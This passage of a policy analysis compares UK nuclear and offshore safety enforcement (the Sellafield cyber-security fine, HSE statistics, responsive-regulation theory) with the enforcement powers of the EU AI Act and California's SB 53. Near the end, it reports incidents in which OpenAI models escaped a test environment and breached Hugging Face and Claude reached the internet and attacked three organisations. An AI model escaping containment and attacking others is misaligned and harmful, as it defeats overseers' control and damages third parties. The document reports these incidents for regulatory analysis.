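The court still thought that such a fine could deter, reform the company and protect the public, provided it made an impression on the people in charge. It therefore considered directors' bonuses. Network Rail had cut them slightly because of its poor record at level crossings, and the judges said the cut should have been very significant. They told the company to give courts full information on bonuses in future, because a smaller bonus can affect a director personally when a fine on the company does not.

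The NDA has since replaced the three multinationals as Sellafield Ltd's owner, so for sentencing purposes the company is now more like Network Rail than like the Sellafield Ltd of 2014.

### The 2024 case

#### The approved security plan

The charges came under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, which make it an offence for the person responsible for a nuclear site to depart from its approved security plan. The maximum penalty for the most serious cases is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both.

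The plan is much like a safety case. ONR's *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2022) tells inspectors to expect claims about security, linked by arguments to evidence. Documents that the plan relies on become part of it, so the duty to comply can extend to detailed procedures that the plan only refers to.

The rules allow a company that cannot keep a commitment in its security plan to ask ONR to approve an amendment, or a plan that lists known gaps and dates for closing them. ONR can also exempt minor departures in advance. Otherwise, the company must report any failure to follow its security plan within 24 hours of learning of it. A site that could not find anyone to carry out a yearly test could therefore have asked ONR to relax the requirement, although ONR might have refused.

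#### The failings and the warnings

ONR investigated Sellafield Ltd's management of cyber security between 2019 and early 2023. It concluded that the company had allowed significant shortfalls to persist, leaving its systems vulnerable to unauthorised access and loss of data. The three charges, as set out in ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls*, were these:

| Date in the charge | How the company failed to comply with its plan |
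|---|---|
| On or before 18 March 2023 | It did not ensure adequate protection of sensitive nuclear information on its information technology network. |
| On and before 19 March 2021 | It did not arrange annual health checks of its operational technology by an authorised tester. |
| On and before 1 March 2022 | It did not arrange annual health checks of its information technology by an authorised tester. |

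Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as cranes and industrial control systems. Information technology includes databases and office networks. The testers had to belong to Check, an official scheme for security testers.

The second and third charges were the simple kind, in which the company broke a specific promise in its plan. The first charge depended on whether protection was "adequate", which is more a matter of judgement. Because the company pleaded guilty, ONR never had to prove at a trial that protection was inadequate.

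The company had been warned. A Financial Times report, reprinted by IENE as *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), describes the sentencing hearing in August. Nigel Lawrence KC, for ONR, told the court that the regulator had pointed out problems for a "number of years" and that the company's own IT provider had given it guidance. In late 2022, independent testers working at ONR's request found weaknesses that could let hackers into the network. Lawrence also said some systems were out of date.

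According to ONR, Sellafield's own staff had also observed that a successful phishing attack (a message that tricks someone into giving access) or a malicious insider might cause the loss or compromise of key data systems. In 2023 an ONR inspector noted that recovery from a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock data and demand payment, could take up to 18 months. Such an attack could also delay work to empty Sellafield's most dangerous buildings.

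More troublingly, Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that the company had assured ONR that it had carried out the annual checks when it had not. ONR did not charge the company with supplying false information, which is a separate matter from failing to follow the plan. The assurance may have been an honest mistake by someone who relied on a colleague's word, but it would still have left ONR with a false picture of the site's defences.

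#### What the two sides disputed

Sellafield Ltd accepted the charges but disputed how serious the danger had been. Its barrister, Paul Greaney KC, told the court that the weaknesses did not create a risk of a radiological accident, and that an intruder who took over the systems could not cause a catastrophe. Lawrence insisted that the breaches were not merely "technical". Both could be right, since an attack might expose secrets or stop the clean-up for months without releasing any radiation.

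They also differed over an incident in April 2022. Lawrence told the court that a subcontractor had emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", and that nothing had flagged the transfer. The company replied that most were the man's personal files and that it had lost no official sensitive information. *Sellafield / Operator Ordered To Pay Nearly £400,000 Over Cybersecurity Failings* (Dalton, 2024) adds that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack, but does not say who found this.

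The most serious allegation, which Martin attributes to The Guardian, was that hacking groups linked to Russia and China had compromised the site. Both the company and the government denied it. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses and did not charge the company over any intrusion.

The lack of evidence of a break-in is somewhat less reassuring because, according to the prosecution, the company's systems did not detect 4,000 files leaving. A skilled intruder might also have left few traces. Both points support better monitoring, but they are not evidence that a break-in took place.

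#### From the charges to the sentence

ONR notified Sellafield Ltd on 28 March 2024 that it would prosecute. The company pleaded guilty to all three charges at the first hearing, on 20 June, according to IOM3's *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty to cyber security offences* (2024). Chief Magistrate Paul Goldspring heard the arguments on sentence at Westminster Magistrates' Court on 8 August. ONR's *Statement Sellafield Ltd sentencing re-scheduled* (2024) gave September as the expected date for sentencing, but Sellafield Ltd was sentenced on 2 October.

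Goldspring fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay prosecution costs of £53,253.20, a total of £385,753.20. He called the failings serious but noted no evidence of actual harm. He judged culpability to be medium, towards the high end, and took account of the guilty plea and the company's public funding. ONR had not asked for a particular amount.

Magistrates' courts could not always impose a fine this large. In 2013, magistrates had to send Sellafield Ltd to the Crown Court over the landfill waste because they could fine it no more than £230,000. *The Nuclear Industries Security (Amendment) Regulations 2017* brought the security offences into line with a wider reform that had removed the upper limit on fines in English magistrates' courts. The limit for summary cases remains in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

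It was ONR's first prosecution under the 2003 Regulations. ONR charged the company, and its announcements mention no charge against any director or manager, although several years of warnings are the kind of history investigators look for when they consider neglect.

### Whether the fine was lenient

The culpability grade is open to question. The health and safety guideline, though not written for security offences, offers a rough comparison because Goldspring used similar terms. It lists letting a breach continue for a long time as a sign of high culpability. ONR found that significant shortfalls had continued for a long time despite its interventions, and those facts would have supported a grade of high.

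The defence described the failings differently from the start. In June, The Record reported, Greaney said that the company had cyber-security systems but that these were "not sufficiently adhered to for a period", which is almost exactly how the guideline describes medium culpability. Goldspring placed the case at the top of medium, close to the boundary between the two accounts. He also attributed the failings to difficulty across the sector in recruiting qualified staff, which makes them look less like indifference.

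Other fines on the same company provide a second comparison. The last column uses the 2012 turnover of £1.6 billion that the Court of Appeal used. The company's income has probably grown since then, so the more recent fines are likely an even smaller share of it.

| Offence | Harm found | Fine | Share of £1.6 billion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Radioactive waste sent to landfill, 2008–2010 | None in effect | £700,000 | 0.044% |
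| Electrical accident, 2020 | One worker burned | £320,000 | 0.020% |
| Fall from a scaffolding ladder, 2021 | One worker's back seriously injured | £400,000 | 0.025% |
| Cyber-security failings, 2019–2023 | None found | £332,500 | 0.021% |

On these figures, the cyber fine was worth less than two hours of the company's income.

The electrical accident burned 15–20% of a worker's body. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty following electrical safety incident* attributes it to inadequate training and a lack of supervision. In the other, a fitter fractured his vertebrae when he fell about ten feet while leaving a chamber slippery with acid. The judge in that 2023 case also put culpability at the upper end of medium and treated Sellafield Ltd as a "very large organisation" (ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined after worker scaffolding ladder fall*).

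The fines for the burns and the cyber failings were almost the same, even though the burns came from a single accident and the cyber case covered four years of poor security at Europe's largest nuclear site. The most likely reason is that the accident had real victims. Courts also consider potential harm, but a judge has to estimate it, and in the cyber case the defence could argue that the worst possible outcome was disruption, not a release of radiation.

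The landfill case is harder to reconcile with the cyber case. Both involved medium culpability, no actual harm and an early guilty plea, yet the landfill fine was more than twice as large. The landfill case involved seven charges rather than three, and Sellafield Ltd had previous convictions for radioactive emissions. Ownership probably mattered too, because private shareholders paid the 2013 fine, whereas the judge in 2024 made an allowance for public funding.

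It is not clear from the published accounts how much the allowance for public funding reduced the fine. In England, a guilty plea at the first opportunity normally earns a reduction of one third. If Goldspring gave the full third, the fine would have been just under £500,000 after the allowance but before the reduction for the plea.

### What a fine does to a state-owned company

Sellafield Ltd runs mostly on public money and court fines go to the government, so fining the company mostly moves public money between government accounts. If the NDA replaces the money, the company loses nothing, and otherwise there is slightly less for the clean-up. A fine of £332,500 is too small to matter much to Sellafield's budget either way.

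A much larger fine, say £30 million, would get the attention of Sellafield Ltd's managers, but it might also delay the removal of waste from a leaking silo. The judge had good reason to take public funding into account. Still, the Court of Appeal's remarks about Network Rail suggest that he could have imposed a larger fine, since the court would have accepted a materially greater one on that company, whose profits also went back into a public service.

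The conviction had effects that did not depend on the size of the fine. The chief executive, Euan Hutton, apologised in a written statement to the court. BBC News' *Sellafield fined for cyber security breaches* reported that Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, had written to the NDA, Sellafield's owner, for assurances that the failings "are being addressed and cannot happen again". Managers whose budget comes from the government may worry more about such a letter than about a fine that the public pays.

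The law also offers more direct ways to hold individuals responsible and get the fault fixed. The NDA could cut executives' bonuses, as the Court of Appeal recommended for Network Rail. ONR could prosecute a director if it had the evidence. Under the Energy Act, a court can order a convicted company to remedy the cause of its offence by a set date, in addition to a fine or instead of one. Disobeying the order is a further offence. Such an order seems well suited to a state-owned company, because the money goes into fixing the problem. ONR's account of the sentence includes no such order, though there may have been less need for one by October 2024, as the company was already making improvements.

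### Whether the prosecution improved security

When the court passed sentence, Paul Fyfe of ONR said there had been "positive improvements during the last year", with new leadership and additional resources in place. ONR has since lowered its level of attention to the site's cyber security by one step.

By Fyfe's account, the improvement began in about October 2023, nearly a year before the fine and some months before ONR announced the prosecution, so the fine cannot have caused it. Fyfe had good reason to credit the prosecution but did not, which makes the explanation about leadership and resources more believable. That explanation also fits the judge's view that a shortage of qualified staff lay behind the failings, since a company can fix a shortage with money and determined recruitment but not by paying a fine.

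The threat of prosecution may still have helped. ONR was investigating before it announced the charges, and a company under investigation usually knows about it. Years of advice had achieved little, as Fyfe acknowledged, and then the company found the money and the people at around the time it faced a possible conviction. A board that expects a prosecution has a strong reason to replace managers and approve spending, partly because a judge will treat a company more leniently if it has already begun to improve.

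The public record does not show which explanation is right. The company's board minutes might, if they record whether the directors approved the extra resources before or after they learned of the investigation.

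## How often each measure is used and whether it changes conduct

The Sellafield case cannot show by itself whether punishment works, but enforcement counts and studies of many workplaces give a broader view. The counts also matter because companies are unlikely to fear a sanction that regulators hardly ever use.

### The offshore figures

As of July 2026, the latest of HSE's yearly offshore safety reports listed in its *Offshore statistics* covered 2024. Moore (2025) summarises that report for a safety training company in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*. Inspectors made 125 planned inspections across 102 installations and identified 616 non-compliance issues, which are failings that the operator has to correct. HSE served 21 improvement notices and 2 prohibition notices. There were no prosecutions, compared with three in 2023.

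The table sets Moore's figures for 2024 beside those in HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022):

| Year | Inspections | Non-compliance issues | Improvement notices | Prohibition notices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 141 | 1,152 | 37 | 6 |
| 2018 | 126 | 1,254 | 30 | 2 |
| 2019 | 174 | 1,062 | 20 | 6 |
| 2020 | 157 | 899 | 24 | 2 |
| 2021 | 114 | 752 | 28 | 0 |
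| 2024 | 125 | 616 | 21 | 2 |

For 2022, the law firm news service Out-Law reports 1,083 issues and no prohibition notices. HSE secured one offshore conviction in 2021.

HSE deals with most issues by writing to the operator. In 2017, 2021 and 2024 it served about one notice for every 27 issues, and in 2019 about one for every 41. An offshore manager who receives a letter can therefore expect that a notice probably won't follow and that prosecution is very unlikely.

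Across all the industries it regulates, HSE completed 246 prosecutions in 2024/25, 96% of which ended in a conviction, and issued over 4,400 notices, or about 18 for every prosecution. About 1,200 of the notices, more than a quarter, prohibited work, compared with 11% of offshore notices between 2012 and 2021. The offshore share may be lower partly because operators there have a legal duty to stop dangerous work themselves. It is also easier for an inspector to visit a building site unannounced than a platform reached by helicopter.

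### ONR's figures

ONR's figures are harder to compare because its headline figures cover incidents that dutyholders report rather than failings that inspectors find. In 2024/25 dutyholders reported 122 significant events, down from 136 the year before. Only 2.4% of all reports led ONR to make preliminary enquiries or open an investigation. Total reports rose by 16%, which ONR regards as a sign of a good reporting culture. The largest category was incidents that might weaken a site's emergency arrangements. The threshold for reporting these is subjective, and many of them are minor.

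ONR's inspection ratings are more comparable to the issues HSE raises. ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025* lists 18 green ratings and two amber ratings for on-site inspections of how sites account for nuclear material.

ONR announces its notices individually. It served at least 15 from January 2024 to autumn 2026, counting fire safety notices, and probably more. Most concerned falls, lifting, electricity or fire. A recent one went to EDF after workers at Hunterston B failed to lay electrical cabling safely in November 2025. Nobody was hurt, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that EDF must review how it builds, maintains and tests all its portable 415-volt equipment there.

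### What the counts leave out

The number of offshore issues almost halved between 2017 and 2024, which might mean that operators were behaving better. HSE also made fewer inspections, but that explains only part of the fall, because the number of issues per inspection dropped from about eight to five. Some issues come from investigations rather than inspections, and HSE inspects poor performers more often and in greater depth. The results therefore do not represent the whole industry, and a change in which installations HSE visits could raise or lower the total.

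The definition of an issue may have changed too. Energy Voice, using HSE's figures at the time, reported 914 issues in 2017. HSE's later report gives 1,152 for that year, 26% more, though it describes revisions as infrequent and usually negligible. The counts of notices differ less. A parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament gives 41 improvement notices for 2017, compared with 37 in HSE's report. About half of the 41 concerned maintenance.

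A count also treats a missing signature and a failed shutdown valve as one issue each. Inspectors' scores add some information about severity. Inspectors rated 26% of inspected topics as poor or worse in 2021 and 30% in 2024. On these scores, performance did not improve even though inspectors raised fewer issues.

In 2021, HSE inspectors raised 752 new issues, while HSE's breakdown of the issues resolved that year adds up to 394, including some from earlier years. Operators may have corrected more faults than this, because HSE does not normally treat an issue as resolved until it has verified the work. Even so, HSE's backlog grows if it resolves half as many issues as it raises.

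The most powerful measure, withholding acceptance of a safety case or permission to operate, hardly appears in the statistics. HSE assessed 57 offshore safety cases in 2021, but that total does not show how many operators had to improve their plant before HSE would accept the case. A table of notices and prosecutions would also omit the 29 months for which Hunterston's Reactor 3 stood idle.

### Persuasion first, with punishment in reserve

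A regulator that sends hundreds of letters and prosecutes almost nobody may be timid, or it may be following the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. The book describes enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the narrow top, licence revocation. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not respond, and moves back down when it does.

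The argument depends on companies having different motives. Some want to obey the law and need only be told what is wrong. If the regulator punishes them straight away, they may become resentful, share less information and fight every decision in court. Others comply only when it is in their interest, and they will exploit a regulator that only persuades. An inspector cannot reliably tell the two apart at the first meeting, but can find out by starting with persuasion and escalating if it fails. The most severe sanctions have most of their effect without being used, because they give a calculating company a reason to settle the matter early.

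British practice has much in common with this. HSE can send a company with a good record a letter instead of a notice, and ONR returned Devonport to routine attention after its leadership improved. But ONR does not treat its measures as steps to be taken in order. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), criticised the pyramid on similar grounds, arguing that a regulator may need to start near the top when the risk is potentially catastrophic.

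The offshore figures for 2024 form a pyramid, but a regulator that was simply afraid of large companies would produce the same shape. Yearly totals cannot rule out that explanation. Someone would have to follow individual issues to see what happened to the operators that ignored their letters.

#### Sanctions too severe to use

A threat works only if the company believes it. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic can rarely use it, and that companies know this. If ONR threatened to revoke Sellafield Ltd's licence, the managers could safely ignore the threat, because the waste would still be there and no other company is ready to take it over. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend having many intermediate sanctions, so that the next step up is always one the regulator could realistically take.

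Britain has the intermediate sanctions, but the fines are probably too small or too unlikely to deter companies on their own. Suppose a repair costs £200,000, and a company that skips it runs a 2% risk of a £1 million fine. The expected fine is only £20,000. A company that considered only these sums would skip the repair unless the fine was at least £10 million. The £332,500 fine for Sellafield's cyber failings was far below that, although in practice directors also worry about accidents, publicity and their own jobs.

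Withholding permission avoids much of this problem. At Hunterston, EDF was certain to lose income without any drastic action by ONR. The threat is weaker where the regulator would have to stop a running plant that the country needs.

### Studies of inspections, penalties and publicity

The best evidence on whether enforcement changes conduct comes from ordinary American workplaces. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Because the choice was random, a later difference between the groups is unlikely to reflect differences that existed beforehand.

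Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or the firms' survival. This is strong evidence that inspections can prevent injuries, but it does not show whether the advice, the orders to correct faults, the fines or the visit itself made the difference.

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Emile Tompa and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. The review graded the evidence from many studies and did not calculate one average effect.

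In *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates, 1998–2005*, Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that inspections of Pennsylvania manufacturers that led to penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19–24% a year over the following two years. Inspections without penalties had no such effect.

These comparisons are more open to bias than the Californian one because inspectors do not penalise workplaces at random. A workplace that receives a penalty usually has more wrong with it, and so more room to improve, than one that passes. Researchers can adjust for past injuries and other differences, but probably not for everything the inspector saw. The findings therefore do not establish that a regulator should fine everyone. They still count against relying on advice alone, and they are consistent with a system in which advice comes with some realistic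 prospect of a penalty.

#### Publicity

Johnson later studied whether other companies learn from one company's punishment. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examines a policy of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which from 2009 issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cut-off, typically $40,000. Workplaces with penalties just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, except that the local and trade press are more likely to hear about them. Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces near each group, which separated the effect of the publicity from the effect of the violations.

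After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance as one press release. He also found signs that employers were mainly worried about how their own workers would react.

This is a large effect for a page of text, and it bears on what British regulators choose to publish. HSE and ONR publish their notices, but neither routinely publishes the letters through which they handle most failings. British companies seem to dislike publicity too, judging by the inspector's evidence in the Chevron case. But the American result may not carry over to Britain, because it comes from towns where many similar employers compete for workers. Britain has only one site like Sellafield, and its few reactor operators already hear about each other's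 problems.

Hinkley Point C is a less encouraging example, though only one. ONR issued four enforcement notices there in January 2024 after inspecting fire safety in a single building. It later took action over fire safety against Bylor, the joint venture of the main civil contractors, and its inspector cited several similar findings from earlier inspections, according to FPA's *Nuclear regulator raises fire safety concerns over Hinkley Point*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hinkley faces fire safety action* describes notices to five other contractors at the site, where inspectors found too few emergency exits and combustible material piled on an escape staircase. Published notices were not enough to prevent similar failings from recurring, even though these companies worked on the same site under the same client and regulator.

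### From common injuries to rare disasters

Injuries are common enough for researchers to measure whether inspections reduce them, but disasters are too rare. Suppose a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen once every 50 years on average. If inspections reduced that risk by 9.4%, as they reduced injuries in California, the average gap would grow to about 55 years. That might save many lives, but nobody could detect the change from the accident record within a lifetime.

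A company can also have a good injury record while being bad at preventing explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling process hazards properly. Moore makes a similar point about British platforms, where nobody died in 2024 but inspectors rated almost a third of topics as poor or worse.

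Penalties may also work differently for safety cases. An inspector can see an unguarded saw, and the owner can fix it in an afternoon. Specialists took more than a year to work out what an earthquake would do to a cracked graphite core, and a fine would not have made the answer easier to find. Haviland and colleagues also did not find their effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and most nuclear sites are larger than that.

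Oil and gas leaks are a useful middle case because they are fairly common and a large one can start a disaster. HSE recorded 47 significant or major releases offshore in 2012 and 16 in 2021. Production also fell, but by much less. HSE served between 17 and 50 notices a year over the same period, so enforcement may well have contributed, as may better equipment, the industry's own campaigns and the closure of old platforms. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

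HSE's own accounts of its work have the same weakness. After noticing that the offshore safety record was stagnating, HSE ran a programme in which inspectors also talked to senior leaders about process safety. Its director of energy, Samantha Peace, considered the programme a success because companies were examining themselves and cooperating to an unprecedented degree. Those changes are encouraging, but they are activity rather than fewer accidents. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) still reported serious failings in how crews isolate equipment before working on it, despite significant enforcement in recent years. Most operators had good written procedures, but crews were not following them.

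The nuclear sector's cyber security is similar. Nuclear-news reported in October 2026 that the Chief Nuclear Inspector still found the sector's cyber "maturity" below the expected level two years after Sellafield Ltd's conviction. Maturity might have been lower without the prosecution, but the case does not seem to have made the rest of the industry comply.

The direction of the American findings probably carries over to major hazards, because companies run these with ordinary managers and budgets, and a visit that can end in a penalty is likely to get more attention than one that cannot. The percentages should not be carried over. The findings are most relevant to failings like those in the studies, such as late maintenance or untested alarms, and least relevant to a safety case that is wrong because nobody has understood the hazard.

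### The complaint that regulation is too cautious

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint to the discussion so far, which assumes that the danger is too little enforcement. The prime minister had asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on civil and defence nuclear regulation, with the stated aim of better delivery without compromising safety. The final report, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*, calls Britain "the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects". It describes regulation as central to the country's decline to this position, and blames growing complexity and aversion to risk.

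According to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), in which ONR explains its response, the taskforce found more process than the risks warranted. Safety cases had become longer and more complicated, and several regulators sometimes covered the same ground. The taskforce made 47 recommendations, including a single commission for nuclear regulation.

This is consistent with the evidence of light enforcement, because a regulator can ask for a very long safety case before it permits an activity and then seldom punish anyone for what happens afterwards. Excessive caution before granting permission can delay new power stations as well as the removal of old waste.

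The taskforce's diagnosis is harder to test than its examples of delay suggest, because a country that builds a reactor once in a generation will have inexperienced suppliers and high costs under almost any regulator. The UK also has too few skilled workers for its nuclear plans. The government has promised more training to address this shortage, which shorter safety cases would not solve.

#### The government's response and ONR's

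The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. It promised to keep safety standards in line with international norms but to apply them proportionately, "including in relation to cost", and to cut guidance that goes further than the law. In the UK government's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (2026), the chancellor set December 2027 as the date for implementing the measures and asked regulators and companies to deal with excessive risk aversion and proceduralism in their own organisations.

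ONR (2025) welcomed the findings, and in its plan for 2026/27 it promises to become "less risk-averse". By March 2026, it had used artificial intelligence to simplify its technical guides for inspectors, making them 36% shorter on average, and had obtained commitments from senior operators to simplify the structure of their safety cases. But it conceded that it had more to do before its inspectors consistently concentrated on the greatest risks. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in September ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers how they would speed up licensing.

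Industry leaders have since joined the calls for reform. ONR's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call for sector-wide culture reset* (2026) describes a joint reply from a new forum of chief executives, who warn of a gap in energy security unless reform happens urgently. Regulated companies can be expected to favour lighter regulation, but they may still be right.

Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations for overhauling nuclear regulation. Government clarifications on how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

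That delay matters for enforcement because inspectors judge a weak safety case partly against ONR's safety assessment principles, as in the cable-fire example. ONR has redrafted these principles to remove unnecessary complexity, but is waiting for a government panel on tolerable risk before it consults on them. If the new principles are less demanding, an inspector may find a smaller shortfall in the same safety case, or none, and send no letter. ONR could therefore become more lenient without changing its enforcement model. It has also published a policy on relevant good practice, in which it reminds inspectors that such practice is not prescribed in law. ONR says the policy does not lower the standard expected of licensees. Comparing inspectors' decisions on the same past safety cases under the old and new guidance would test this.

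## What AI laws now let regulators do about a deficient safety case

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to write a document called a safety case. The nearest equivalent is a safety framework, in which a company describes how it will test its most advanced models for serious dangers and what it will do if it finds any. Because a framework covers many models, it resembles a nuclear licensee's arrangements for producing safety cases more than it resembles the safety case for a particular reactor.

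The AI laws differ in which of a developer's failures they cover. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model, before release, for the ability to break into other organisations' computers. The developer could fail in three ways. It might never publish the framework. It might publish it but skip the test for one model to release it sooner. Or it might run every test, but with tasks so easy that a dangerous model passes.

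### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Under Article 55, they must evaluate these models, partly through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. Most of these companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company that hasn't signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

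#### Getting information and testing the model

*Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* of the EU AI Act contain the European Commission's main powers short of a fine. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a company's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The company's lawyers may answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is misleading. ONR brought no charge over Sellafield Ltd's incorrect assurance about its yearly security checks, but the Commission could fine an AI company just for negligently giving a similarly incorrect assurance in reply to a formal request.

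The AI Office can also evaluate the model under Article 92 if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can use independent experts for this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the detailed procedure, allows evaluators as much access as the company's employees have. That can include the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The European Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

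The AI Office could use these powers to discover that the hacking test in the example was too easy, because its experts could set harder tasks and see whether the model completed them.

#### Requiring changes or withdrawing a model

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a company comply with certain duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, which makes a request closer to an improvement notice than to advice.

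Article 93 is awkward to apply to a weak safety framework. Its provision on compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To require mitigation, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". A British inspector, by contrast, can serve an improvement notice because the dutyholder is breaking the law, without first testing the plant. Oddly, Article 93 does not require an evaluation or a finding of concern before the Commission orders a model's withdrawal. The measure need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect strong evidence.

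If, during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, a company offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making the offer legally binding and taking no further action.

The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the company appears to have broken the Act. This power is the closest equivalent to a prohibition notice, though a prohibition notice does not require a breach. A company might challenge the power itself, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures and the Commission created them in rules meant to settle procedure.

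The explicit stop powers in these provisions concern a model's availability on the EU market. None of the provisions expressly lets the Commission halt a training run or stop a company from using a model internally.

#### Fines

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies if the company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds or misstates information, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission requested.

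A fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information, but the official text has a single ceiling for all four grounds. For Sellafield Ltd, 3% of the £1.6 billion turnover that the Court of Appeal used would be £48 million, about 144 times the company's fine in 2024. This compares a maximum with an actual fine, and nobody yet knows how close to the maximum the Commission's fines will be.

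Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Article 101 provides only for fines on companies, whereas under British law a director can also be guilty of the company's offence.

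#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, the EU amended the Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus. Christoph explains that the Commission proposed it mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and that the delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. The package did give the AI Office responsibility for AI products that a company builds on its own model.

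In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. ONR and HSE work in much the same way.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies by 1 September.

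Two incidents have since tested the Act. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

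#### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Both incidents happened before release, and the Act exempts research. Lawyers quoted in October thought the exemption put testing outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act's text partly supports the Commission, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic were also already providing other models in the EU. But if the exemption prevails, a company could run a dangerous model in its own laboratory for months before the Act applied to it, as if a nuclear site licence took effect only when the power station began selling electricity.

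### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties as publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. Only large developers must have a framework, and an analysis by the California State Assembly indicates that developers making less than $500 million face a lighter transparency requirement.

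The Act focuses on catastrophic risk, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An accident like the fall at Sellafield, which injured one worker, would be far below this threshold.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does any of the following, as set out in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026):

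- It fails to publish or send the state a compliant document that the Act requires.
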